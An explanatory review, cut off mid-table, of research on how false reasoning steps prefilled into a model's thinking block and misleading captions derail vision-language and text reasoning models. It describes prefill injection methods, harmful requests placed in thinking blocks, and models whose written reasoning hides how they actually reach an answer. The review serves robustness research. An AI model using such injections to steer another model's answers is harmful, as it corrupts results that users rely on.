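# How wrong reasoning steps and misleading captions affect multimodal reasoning models

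## How multimodal models reason about images, and how their robustness is tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about scanned pages. Many newer ones are reasoning VLMs, which write step-by-step text about the image before answering. The answer depends on that text and the user's prompt as well as the image, so one false sentence in either text can lead to a wrong answer about an image the model otherwise reads correctly. Researchers study this weakness by inserting false sentences and counting how many answers change.

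### Images and text in one context

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, divides a modern VLM into a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that connects the two. The language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a vector (a long list of numbers). The encoder turns a picture into vectors that the language model can take in alongside those. In Qwen2.5-VL, an open model family from Alibaba and the starting point for several reasoning VLMs discussed below, the encoder cuts the image into squares 14 pixels on a side. A small network then merges each group of four neighbouring squares into one vector of the same size as a word's, as the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains. Google's Gemma 3 compresses harder. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 by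 896 pixels first becomes 4,096 patches, which the model averages down to 256 visual tokens. (Qwen2.5-VL would make 1,024 out of the same picture.)

From there on the picture has no channel of its own. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), summarising the Qwen2.5-VL design, describes the image vectors as "simply put in the context of the language model", like those of any other token. The context is the whole sequence from which the model computes its next token, and the computation has this form:

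$$p(y \mid v, x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $x$ for the prompt text, $y_t$ for the output token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for all the output before it. The model takes visual tokens only as input and generates only text. Developers leave the visual tokens out of the training loss, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes.

The tests described below depend on this formula. Since $v$ appears in every factor, the image is as available to the model when it generates the last word as when it generates the first. And $y_{<t}$ does not record who wrote the earlier words, so if someone else writes the start of the output, the model continues from it just as it would if it had written the same words itself.

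### Reasoning before the answer

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Current reasoning models put it in a thinking block, a marked-off part of the output. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* documentation, for example, shows responses from its Claude models with thinking blocks followed by text blocks.

Writing out reasoning before answering can lower a model's accuracy. In *Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model (about 200 million parameters) on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and gave it the text of each question without the picture. It scored 81.63% when it answered directly and 69.32% when it wrote its reasoning first. The group then had one model write the reasoning and a second model answer from it, and examined 50 randomly chosen errors. In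 28 of them (56%), the reasoning contained invented facts that misled the answer. For example, on a question about whether two magnets would attract or repel, the model wrongly stated that the south pole of one was closest to the south pole of the other, then validly inferred that they would repel.

Adding a caption of the image raised accuracy only from 78.57% to 79.37%. Adding visual features raised it to 85.31% and corrected 17 of the 28 hallucinated cases (60.7%). The 56% hallucination figure is a share of a small sample of errors, so it does not measure how often the model hallucinated overall. The model behind that figure also received no image, so the same kind of error is harder to explain in today's VLMs, which do.

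Reinforcement learning made long chains of thought standard. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the basic method, applied only to text. The model answered each question 16 times, a program checked the final answers, and training made the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for keeping the reasoning inside the proper tags. Neither part graded the reasoning itself. During training, the outputs grew longer and the model began to re-check its steps and try alternatives, while its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

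VLM developers have applied this to images. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes training on long written-out reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on roughly 30,000 questions whose answers a rule or program can verify. Only some of the questions include images.

The effect of such training on robustness is hard to predict. The habit of re-checking should help a model catch false statements. But when the reward covers only the answer and the format, the model isn't penalized for misdescribing the image unless the error makes its answer wrong.

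### Two ways in for a false sentence

An Apple study by Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, illustrates both misleading captions and wrong reasoning steps with a question about how many chairs are in an image. The options are 1, 2, 5 and 3. The experimenters pick a wrong option at random, here five, and insert it into a template. In the Wrong-Caption condition, the prompt includes the sentence "This is an image with five chairs." In Wrong-Think, they leave the prompt unaltered and begin the model's thinking block with a sentence that restates the question, followed by "The image provided displays that there are five chairs." The image and answer options are the same in both conditions. Either insertion lowers the accuracy of the open models in the study.

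Experimenters use a prefill, which is text placed at the start of the model's output, to put a false sentence into the thinking block. They write the marker that opens the thinking block, then the false sentence, and the model continues from there.

The technique began as a developer tool rather than an attack. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude’s response* documentation recommended it for enforcing a format or skipping a preamble, though not in combination with extended thinking. Claude 4.6 and later models do not accept prefills, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a changelog entry from the software vendor Agno. Some Claude models now also tie each thinking block to the conversation that came before it, and the service can reject a request in which the two do not match, according to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* page.

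Prefill experiments therefore mostly use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. For closed models (OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and two versions of Google's Gemini), Zhao and colleagues wrote the false reasoning into the prompt and insisted that the model start its thinking from it. This only approximates prefilling, because the false reasoning now comes from the user, and a model that goes along with it may just be following an instruction.

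Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) argue in *Seeing Is Not Checking* that this ambiguity is one reason to use prefilling. A model may accept a claim in the prompt because it is complying with the user, whereas a claim in the thinking block is an intermediate step that the model could check. Prefilling also puts the same claim at the same position in every model's reasoning, which doesn't happen when models reason freely. Their false statements differ a little from the chair example. For a photograph of a tennis player in black shorts, the inserted sentence directly gives the wrong answer, blue. For charts, it misstates one plotted value, and the model still has to do the sum that leads to the wrong total.

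In all of these tests, the context contains the image evidence that refutes the false sentence. The tokens that encode the chairs remain there while the model writes, so it could use them to contradict the sentence at any point. But when 256 tokens represent 4,096 patches, a small chair in a corner may be hard to make out, and the model may miscount the chairs even without a false sentence. A good test has to exclude such questions.

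Errors like the wrong chair counts that experimenters prefill can also enter a model's context in ordinary use. A model may misread the image in the first line of its reasoning and build on the mistake. A photograph may carry metadata, such as a caption or a file description, that belongs to a different picture. Retrieved text is another source. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* describes training the model to call image and text search when it meets an unfamiliar entity, and the results go into the same context as everything else. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* describes much of the available material mixing images and text as noisy and lacking any meaningful link between the two. That description concerns training data, but a search tool draws on much the same web.

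### Measuring the effect

Suppose a test has $N$ questions. For a question $x$, let $a^+$ be the correct answer, $a^-$ the wrong answer that the false statement implies, and $\hat{a}^{(s)}(x)$ the answer the model gives when experimenters insert the statement $s$. The statement can be false ($s^-$), true ($s^+$), neutral ($s^{\text{neut}}$) or absent ($\emptyset$). Base accuracy is accuracy with nothing inserted:

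$$\text{Base accuracy} = \frac{|\{x : \hat{a}^{(\emptyset)}(x) = a^+\}|}{N}$$

Zhao and colleagues compare this figure with accuracy on the same questions after a false insertion, and the difference is the accuracy drop. Lyu and colleagues report drops too, but their main measures start from a narrower group of questions, the capable set $\mathcal{C}$. It holds the questions that a model answers correctly both with nothing inserted and with the true statement inserted:

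$$\mathcal{C} = \{x : \hat{a}^{(\emptyset)}(x) = a^+ \text{ and } \hat{a}^{(s^+)}(x) = a^+\}$$

Within that set they count what happens under the false statement:

$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{C} : \hat{a}^{(s^-)}(x) = a^+\}|}{|\mathcal{C}|} \qquad \text{Adoption rate} = \frac{|\{x \in \mathcal{C} : \hat{a}^{(s^-)}(x) = a^-\}|}{|\mathcal{C}|}$$

The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a model can also give a third answer or reach its length limit before answering. "Recovery" refers only to the final answer, so a model can recover even if its reasoning never mentions that the inserted sentence was false.

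The following example is invented. Two models, A and B, answer the same 1,000 questions.

| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with nothing inserted | 800 | 500 |
| Right with a true statement inserted | 940 | 900 |
| Right in both cases (capable set) | 780 | 480 |
| Right with a false statement inserted | 500 | 200 |
| – of these, in the capable set | 468 | 180 |
| Capable set: gives the implied wrong answer | 273 | 264 |
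| Capable set: gives some other answer or none | 39 | 36 |
| **Accuracy drop from base** | **30 points** | **30 points** |
| **Recovery rate** | **60%** | **37.5%** |
| **Adoption rate** | **35%** | **55%** |

Models A and B both lose 30 points, which is the relevant number for someone who wants to know how much worse a product will score when its captions are wrong. But B started with far fewer correct answers and kept little more than a third of them, while A kept 60%. The recovery rate measures this share, which shows how likely a model that can read the picture is to keep its correct reading when given a false sentence.

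In real data, how fragile a model looks can depend on the baseline used to measure its drop in accuracy. On 1,000 questions about everyday photographs, Lyu and colleagues report the drop from accuracy with a true statement to accuracy with a false one. By this measure, Kimi-VL, from the Chinese company Moonshot, looks much more fragile than Baidu's ERNIE-4.5-VL, with a drop of 81.1 points against 58.6. Measured from base accuracy, however, ERNIE has the larger drop, 67.4 points against 62.8. The order changes because the true statement raises Kimi-VL's accuracy from 79.3% to 97.6% and, oddly, lowers ERNIE's from 79.4% to 70.6%. ERNIE also has a slightly lower recovery rate, 16.2% against 19.8%, though the uncertainty intervals overlap.

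Recovery rates are hard to compare across models because each model has a different capable set. Kimi-VL's contains 786 of the photograph questions, while ERNIE's contains only 555. Lyu and colleagues therefore also compare their ten models on the 544 photograph questions that all of them answer correctly unaided. Adoption rates are hard to interpret when a question has only two options, such as yes or no. Every wrong answer is then the one the false sentence implies, so the adoption rate cannot distinguish a model that followed the sentence from one that made some other error.

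### Why neutral and true insertions are needed

Any insertion changes the input, and the unfamiliar format alone might lower a model's accuracy, so researchers test the effect of a neutral insertion. Zhao and colleagues used the caption "This is an image.", which left accuracy largely unchanged. Lyu and colleagues opened the thinking block with a sentence about examining the image carefully. With this sentence, their models still answered 94.3% of the capable set correctly on average on the photograph questions. Some answers would change between runs anyway, because each model gives a single sampled answer per question. Recovery rates on those questions should therefore be compared with about 94% rather than 100%.

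Sometimes accuracy falls even with the neutral control. On mathematics problems shown as page images, the neutral sentence cut the accuracy of GLM-4.1V-9B, another open model, from 90.2% to 69.6%, about as much as the false statement did (to 70.2%). The true statement left it at 87.3%, so prefilling itself does little harm here either, and the neutral wording seems to have an effect of its own. Without the neutral control, a reader would blame the falsehood for the whole loss under the false statement.

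True insertions also keep a model from passing the test by rejecting every inserted sentence. Such a model would have an excellent recovery rate but would be useless with an accurate caption. When Zhao and colleagues added captions to training data, they mixed correct ones with false ones for the same reason. They reasoned that a model trained with only false captions would quickly learn to distrust or invert whatever the caption claimed.

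## Wrong steps inserted into text-only reasoning

Researchers were inserting mistakes into models' reasoning before today's reasoning models existed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* to test whether written reasoning affects the answer at all. If the question alone determines a model's answer, a mistake in the reasoning should not change it.

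The experiments used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model and eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's chains of thought averaged about four sentences. A second model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, the assistant model continued from there, and the experimenters then asked for its final answer. In one algebra problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The rewritten sentence changed 24% to 20%. The assistant model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

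The summary score is roughly the share of answers that change, averaged over the mistake's possible positions. It was 0.52 for AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and 0.07 for ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. Without writing any reasoning, the model scored 28% on AQuA and 96% on ARC Easy. So it seems to depend on its reasoning mainly for questions it can't answer well without it.

Lanham and colleagues considered a changed answer a good result because it meant that the answer depended on the reasoning, but in robustness tests the same change counts as a failure. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, since the model may have ignored its reasoning or used it and corrected the inserted mistake.

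### Spotting a bad thought and recovering from it

Reasoning models write much longer chains and often stop to re-check them. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested how much that habit helps. Most of their experiments used five DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, smaller models (7 to 70 billion parameters) distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from mathematics, science and coding, and the group prepared four kinds of unhelpful text for them:

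- **Uninformative:** rambling that never touches the problem.
- **Irrelevant:** reasoning about a completely different question.
- **Misdirecting:** reasoning about a slightly altered question, such as finding p(6) for a polynomial of degree 3 when the real question asks for p(8) and degree 5.
- **Incorrect:** reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer, written by an error-prone model with 1.5 billion parameters.

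When Yang and colleagues asked the models whether these texts were useful, the larger models were almost perfect at spotting the irrelevant ones, but all the models did badly on the incorrect ones. The group then prefilled the thinking block with the same texts and left it open so that the models could change course. Accuracy fell for every kind of text, by up to 92% of its original value. Irrelevant texts were among the most damaging, even though the larger models could easily identify them.

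The group read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant thought was inserted into its reasoning. In 28 of them, the model continued with the irrelevant problem. In 29, it stopped at least once to re-check its work, but that work was on the wrong problem.

When the inserted text was only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, larger models did worse. The smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and two other model families showed a similar trend. With full-length irrelevant thoughts, size made little difference. Prompting the models to re-check their reasoning didn't solve the problem. An instruction to find and correct mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the inserted text raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts,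 but only to about half its normal level at most.

In another experiment, Yang and colleagues placed harmful requests either in the user's message or in the thinking block of a model that was working on a harmless question. Larger R1-Distill models resisted better than smaller ones when the request was in the message, but the smallest models resisted best when it was in the thinking block. This matters for comparing Wrong-Think and Wrong-Caption tests, because robustness to false text in one place may not predict robustness in the other.

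### Kinds of error and model size

Larger models are much more robust when the inserted text is an ordinary arithmetic error. Aravindan and Kejriwal (*Fragile Thoughts*, 2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to GSM8K problems (grade-school word problems) and had the models finish the solutions. They altered the steps in five ways and tested each type of alteration on 100 problems. They define robustness as accuracy with altered steps divided by accuracy with intact steps. The last column shows how much their fitted line rises in robustness for a tenfold increase in parameters.

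| Alteration | Average accuracy, intact steps | Average accuracy, altered steps | Rise in robustness per tenfold size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in an equation | 96.4% | 78.4% | 0.194 |
| Change of units | 94.8% | 86.2% | 0.065 |
| False equation attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% | 0.026 |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% | 0.031 |
| Superfluous steps | 97.8% | 97.4% | 0.006 |

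Inserting a wrong result cut Ministral 3B's accuracy from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. The slopes are rough because Aravindan and Kejriwal had to guess the sizes of the closed models. The slopes at the bottom of the table are small mostly because the small models had lost little accuracy.

Not all of these alterations are false. A typical change of units turns 240 minutes into 14,400 seconds, which is the same length of time. Some questions never specify a unit for the answer, so part of the loss from unit changes may come from the scoring. The false equation attributed to the author appears next to the correct one and can be absurd. In one example, the author supposedly thinks that three quarters of 4,000 is −8,528. Unsurprisingly, most models rejected these false equations.

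Size helped here but hurt in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, perhaps because the inserted content was a wrong sum here and a different problem there. The location of the inserted text probably differed too. Gemini 3 Flash wrote in one reply that "The partial solution had a typo", which suggests that the models received the steps as someone else's work and not as their own thinking. That would fit the finding that larger R1-Distill models resist harmful requests better when the requests are in the user's message. But neither study varied content and location separately, so this explanation is a guess.

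### How hard the task is for the model

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, argue that task difficulty matters far more than the kind of error. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. They sorted the continuations into three groups: bypasses, where the model continues correctly without mentioning the error; self-corrections, where it points out the error and recovers; and propagations, where it follows the error to a wrong answer.

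Jia and Mu tested their main model, Gemma-2-9B, on GSM8K, MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks). They repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

| Task | Gemma: base accuracy | Gemma: bypass | Gemma: self-correction | Gemma: propagation | Llama: propagation | R1-Distill: propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
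| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The type of error confounds this comparison, because the GSM8K errors were changed numbers or operators, while the others were verbal, such as a confident assertion of the wrong option. Jia and Mu therefore swapped the error types. Verbal errors on GSM8K propagated in only 6.5% of cases. Numerical errors propagated in 64.5% of cases on BBH's multistep arithmetic, but in fewer than 20% on its logic and counting tasks, where a changed number often has no bearing on the answer. In a regression over all 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and error type for 0.8%. Difficulty also seems to matter within MMLU, where the format is constant and propagation ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology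 to 53.7% in global facts.

The propagation figures are more reliable than the other two. When Jia and Mu reworded the instructions for the language model that sorted the continuations, the share of non-propagating cases labelled as bypass ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the wording. Two human annotators agreed on every propagation label, but they found 24% propagation in a random sample of BBH cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. The ranking of the three tasks did not change.

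R1-Distill is an exception to the pattern because it propagates few errors despite its low base accuracy (20.2% on BBH). Jia and Mu attribute this to its reasoning training. However, they altered steps in the response after the thinking block, not in the thinking itself, where Yang and colleagues found models of the same family easy to derail.

Absolute numbers don't transfer well between these studies, even for the same model and problems. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's test, arithmetic errors lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 35 points, but in Jia and Mu's test the model propagated only 12.4% of errors. Jia and Mu altered the model's own reasoning, whereas Aravindan and Kejriwal altered the terse solutions that come with the dataset. This difference could explain some of the gap.

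### Early errors and late errors

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that an early error does the most damage because everything after it builds on it. They had two reasoning models answer each of 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition 64 times. They counted everything up to the first "Alternatively" as the first step and forced an answer at that point. When this early answer was wrong, final accuracy was 40% lower on average. This correlation doesn't show that the early error caused the drop, because a difficult problem can make both answers wrong. The group sorted the problems by difficulty, but that removes only part of this effect.

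The researchers also took the correct write-up from the end of a response, removed the sentences that gave away the answer, changed the remaining mentions of it by 1 or 10, and inserted the edited text at the start of the thinking block. Compared with inserting the unaltered text, this lowered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 94.8% to 28.5% and Qwen3-8B's from 71.4% to 37.0%. The effect is large, but the inserted text is close to a complete solution with a wrong answer, so it is hardly a first step in the usual sense.

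Their benchmark, LaBoR, uses faulty opening steps that a model really wrote. It has 53 problems, and the group kept only openings from which two R1-Distill models had failed to recover. Even so, most models lost only 3.7 to 11.4 points, and the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost none. (There was less to lose, since the best model solved only 47.2% of the problems.)

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, reach the opposite conclusion. They changed a number or reversed an operator in one step of a correct GSM8K solution and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct continue. In four-step solutions, a wrong number lowered accuracy by 14.6 points at step 2, 29.6 at step 3 and 51.7 at step 4. They suggest that a model becomes committed to its line of reasoning as it goes on. A simpler explanation for step 4 is that the last step normally contains the answer, so the model has no later step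 in which to correct it.

Another problem is that figures in an appendix to the same paper are hard to reconcile with its main result. Numerical errors at steps 2, 3 and 4 caused nearly equal losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points. The group's correction method, ASCoT, which checks late steps more strictly, provides some indirect support for the main result. It scored 86.9% on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B, against 84.3% when it treated all steps alike.

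| | Liao and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models in the insertion test | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-8B (long reasoning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (short reasoning) |
| Problems | Competition mathematics | Grade-school word problems |
| Inserted error | Near-complete solution with a wrong result | One wrong number or operator |
| Positions with reported results | First step only | Second step to last step |

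These differences explain much of the disagreement. A "first step" in LaBoR averages 1,355 tokens, many times the length of a whole GSM8K solution. The two groups also tested different positions, so a first-step error could be harmful and a last-step error even more harmful.

Jia and Mu's results are harder to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, because Jia and Mu inserted the same kinds of error at different points in the chain. Propagation fell from 33.5% for errors a quarter of the way through to 27.4% at the middle and 22.5% at three quarters. Errors at three quarters still left the model some room to recover, which an error in the last step of a GSM8K solution does not. Errors also propagated more when more steps followed, from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. But among chains with three or four steps left, errors in the middle propagated less than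 both early and late ones. So it's doubtful that position has one simple effect independent of the length of the remaining chain and the difficulty of the task.

### Correct answers after corrupted reasoning

A wrong chain of thought doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored the thinking block and the final answer separately. They prefilled the thinking block for each problem with the start of a solution, written by GPT-5, that stopped right after an arithmetic error. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. After the inserted error "3 + 4 = 6", the thinking of a 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model ended at $20. In its response, the model then added 3 and 4 correctly and gave the right answer, $18.

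On GSM8K, the three R1-Distill models in the study reached the right answer after wrong thinking in 55% to 78% of cases, and corrected the error within the thinking block in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast, openly corrected the error in 42.7% of cases and reached the right answer after wrong thinking in 20.1%.

Phan and colleagues call this hidden self-correction and argue that the model detects the error internally but doesn't mention it in writing. They considered two other explanations. The first was that the models might have memorised the answers to public problems, but the pattern persisted on new problems in the style of GSM8K. The second was that the models might ignore their thinking and solve the problem afresh in the response. To test the second explanation, the group kept the error and varied what surrounded it. The table shows how often the models still answered GSM8K problems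 correctly after wrong thinking.

| Variant | R1-Distill 8B | R1-Distill 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard insertion | 55.1% | 74.0% |
| "Wait" added after the error | 21.8% | 30.3% |
| Thinking block closed right after the error | 67.3% | 80.1% |
| Question hidden | 41.4% | 66.8% |
| Response forced to begin "Based on my thinking above" | 31.6% | 62.6% |

The drop after "Wait" doesn't necessarily mean fewer right answers. Phan and colleagues attribute it to the model openly correcting the error, which moves a case out of this category. They treat the results with the question hidden as evidence against the idea that the model solves the problem afresh in its response. That evidence is limited, because the thinking can contain enough information to solve the problem without the question. In their example, it includes the 3 eggs eaten, the 4 others used, the 16 and the $2. The forced opening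 words encourage the model to rely on its thinking but can't make it do so. A fresh solution therefore remains a plausible explanation, and it would also explain the high rates when the thinking block closes early.

The group did find that they could influence recovery by changing the model's internal activations. They averaged the difference in activations between responses that recovered from bad thinking and responses that followed sound thinking. Adding this difference during generation raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the corrupted GSM8K problems from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. Jia and Mu had less success with a similar method on Gemma. Using one activation direction had no effect, and using eight together changed the outcome in 14 of 57 propagating cases.

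Models recover much less often from their own errors than from inserted ones. In ordinary runs, the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model reached a wrong conclusion in its thinking on 17.5% of GSM8K problems, and despite this answered correctly on 1.9% of all problems, or about one in nine of those cases. The difference probably arises because experimenters insert errors into many problems the model can solve, while its own errors occur mostly on problems it can't. Recovery rates from inserted errors may therefore overstate how often models recover from their own.

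### What text-only tests leave out about images

A model can reject "3 + 4 = 6" without checking anything else, but it can detect a false claim about a picture, such as "There are five chairs", only by comparing it with the picture. The closest text-only equivalent is the misdirecting thought used by Yang and colleagues, which can be sound in itself and wrong only because it doesn't match the question. The models they tested also had trouble recovering from these thoughts, but the question was in text, so the models could compare it with the thought phrase by phrase.

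When a text-only model follows a false step, it has either not checked the step or checked it badly. A VLM can also follow a false step because it checked the right part of the image but misperceived it. Text-only experiments can't measure how often this happens.

The high propagation on MMLU's global facts is also weak evidence about how models handle images. Nothing in those questions contradicts a false statement, so the model can check it only against what it learned in training, whereas a VLM has the picture in its context. To learn whether visual evidence is harder to use than written evidence, researchers need to give the same model false statements about images and about text, inserted in the same way.

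## False statements placed at the start of a multimodal model's thinking

Two groups have inserted false statements about an image at the start of a vision-language model's thinking. Zhao and colleagues used a template and measured how far accuracy fell on standard benchmarks. Lyu and colleagues prepared a statement for each question and compared false statements with neutral and true ones. They also repeated the test with written evidence in place of the image.

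### The Wrong-Think test

Zhao and colleagues generated most of their false statements automatically. Questions within a benchmark tend to follow a fixed pattern, such as "Where is the cat relative to the sofa?", so a program can pick out the objects and fill in the template with a random wrong option, as in the chair example. When a question has only two options, the program uses the wrong one. One set of questions has free-form answers, so the group had a language model write wrong answers and checked each one by hand.

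Five of the eight benchmarks test counting and spatial relations: 3DSRBench, CV-Bench, WhatsUp and two parts of Spatial-MM. One part of Spatial-MM has about 2,000 questions on the position or direction of objects, and the other has about 310 "multihop" questions that take at least two steps. The other three benchmarks are broader. MMBench mixes perception with common sense, MME-RealWorld-Lite uses everyday scenes such as the view from a car, and V\* asks about fine details, such as which cartoon character is on a clock. On these three, the false text can include evidence for its claim. For a picture of people near an elephant, it cites their "cautious posture, wide spacing, and fearful expressions" as evidence that they are afraid.

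All five models started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and their developers used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason. SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial specialise in spatial questions, and Video-R1 was trained on video as well as images. Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker were first trained to imitate reasoning produced with the help of DeepSeek-R1.

Wrong-Think lowered accuracy substantially, although several models still scored well on the spatial benchmarks. Accuracy often fell most on MME-RealWorld and V\*, where several models lost most of their accuracy and others still scored moderately. A model that followed every false statement would score zero, well below chance, because the statement always points to a wrong option. Accuracy also fell in InternVL3-8B and a model finetuned from it, so the weakness isn't specific to the Qwen family.

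Zhao and colleagues only plot these accuracies, but they give figures for a smaller test in which the model draws a box around a described object. They inserted a thought with an instruction to focus on the wrong side of the image. They then measured the overlap between the model's box and the correct one as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average overlap fell by 11% for Vision-R1, 19% for Video-R1, 22% for VLAA-Thinker and 80% for SpaceR.

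It is less clear that the false sentence moved the models' boxes in the direction it described. The boxes moved that way in only 33% to 45% of cases, and random movement would do so about half the time. The test also had no neutral sentence for comparison, so part of SpaceR's collapse may come from inserting any text at all.

The question-answering benchmarks provide better evidence that the content of the sentence matters. When the group inserted a correct statement, accuracy rose well above normal. They also tested whether models followed the false statement only because they had to choose an answer. When the group added an "I'm not sure" option, the five models chose it for 0.7% to 8.4% of questions under Wrong-Think, about the same as with nothing inserted (0.6% to 8.1%). The false statement apparently misled the models without making them more likely to express uncertainty.

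### How much the models needed their reasoning

A wrong chain of thought replaces the reasoning the model would have written itself, so accuracy might fall because useful reasoning is missing, even if the false statement itself doesn't affect the answer. Zhao and colleagues tested this with a condition called Stop-Think. They gave the model a completed thinking block containing only "Okay let's see. This should be the final answer." The model then had to answer at once.

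The table shows normal accuracy in percent, with the change under Stop-Think in brackets. The first column of scores is for the original model without reasoning training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | 55.25 | 56.66 (−1.40) | 56.56 (+0.28) | 54.22 (−0.55) | 57.59 (−1.18) | 53.27 (+1.28) |
| CV-Bench | 78.60 | 78.12 (−1.28) | 72.68 (+0.32) | 73.84 (−0.64) | 77.01 (+0.49) | 82.29 (+1.52) |
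| Spatial-MM, objects | 69.99 | 72.24 (−0.13) | 69.47 (−0.51) | 68.70 (−2.25) | 71.40 (−0.26) | 70.37 (+0.97) |
| Spatial-MM, multihop | 61.17 | 54.37 (+6.15) | 50.16 (−0.97) | 54.37 (0.00) | 58.25 (+1.30) | 55.99 (+5.18) |
| WhatsUp | 96.89 | 96.75 (−0.09) | 94.57 (−0.71) | 95.04 (+0.19) | 97.44 (+0.57) | 94.43 (+2.28) |
| MMBench | 86.41 | 86.71 (−0.44) | 85.77 (−0.54) | 82.76 (+2.86) | 86.41 (+0.05) | 80.00 (+1.73) |
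| MME-RealWorld | 43.30 | 41.69 (+1.15) | 39.03 (−2.66) | 47.68 (+4.22) | 43.56 (−6.41) | 44.35 (+3.86) |
| V\* | 78.53 | 59.16 (+3.14) | 54.45 (−5.76) | 80.63 (−2.62) | 63.35 (0.00) | 76.96 (+2.09) |

The models did about as well without their reasoning. Accuracy rose in 20 of the 40 cases, fell in 18 and stayed the same in two, for an average change of +0.3 points. ViGoRL-Spatial did better without reasoning on every benchmark. Even on the multihop questions, which should need reasoning most, no model lost more than a point, and the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat all five of its reasoning descendants. (Individual changes can be noisy. SpaceR's gain of 6.15 points there amounts to about 19 questions.)

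So lost reasoning is a poor explanation for the damage under Wrong-Think. This differs from what Lanham and colleagues found in text, where the model's answers depended on its reasoning mainly when it couldn't answer well without reasoning. These VLMs can answer most of these questions without reasoning, but a false statement at the start of their thinking still misleads them. However, the table compares averages, and a model may get different questions right with and without reasoning.

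Reasoning made the models more certain of their answers. Zhao and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more continuations. Entropy rose under Stop-Think for all five models on each of the four benchmarks in that analysis. On 3DSRBench, Vision-R1's entropy rose from 0.000024 to 0.10, while its accuracy moved by about half a point. On these tasks, much of the effect of reasoning seems to be greater confidence in an answer the model would have given anyway.

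### Neutral, true and false statements compared

The Wrong-Think results include questions that the models can't answer even without a false statement. On MME-RealWorld, every model's normal accuracy is below 50%. Zhao and colleagues also tested a neutral sentence only as a caption, not in an open thinking block. Lyu and colleagues addressed both problems.

Their benchmark has 3,000 questions in three equal parts. The first part uses photographs from the GQA dataset; 706 of its questions are about colours, and the rest are about materials and about states or poses. The second part is about charts, and most of its questions require combining several values. The third part has competition mathematics problems that the group turned into page images, so the model has to read every number from the picture.

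GPT and Gemini drafted a true and a false sentence for each question. Another solver checked the sentences using only the image, and people audited the results. In one mathematics problem about integers from 1 to 100, the false sentence gives the wrong upper limit.

Ten open-weight reasoning VLMs from seven families, with 7 to 35 billion parameters, answered every question four times, once with nothing inserted and once each with a neutral, a true and a false sentence at the start of the thinking block. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens.

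| | Photographs | Charts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions: accuracy** | | | |
| Nothing inserted | 81.7% | 86.8% | 95.3% |
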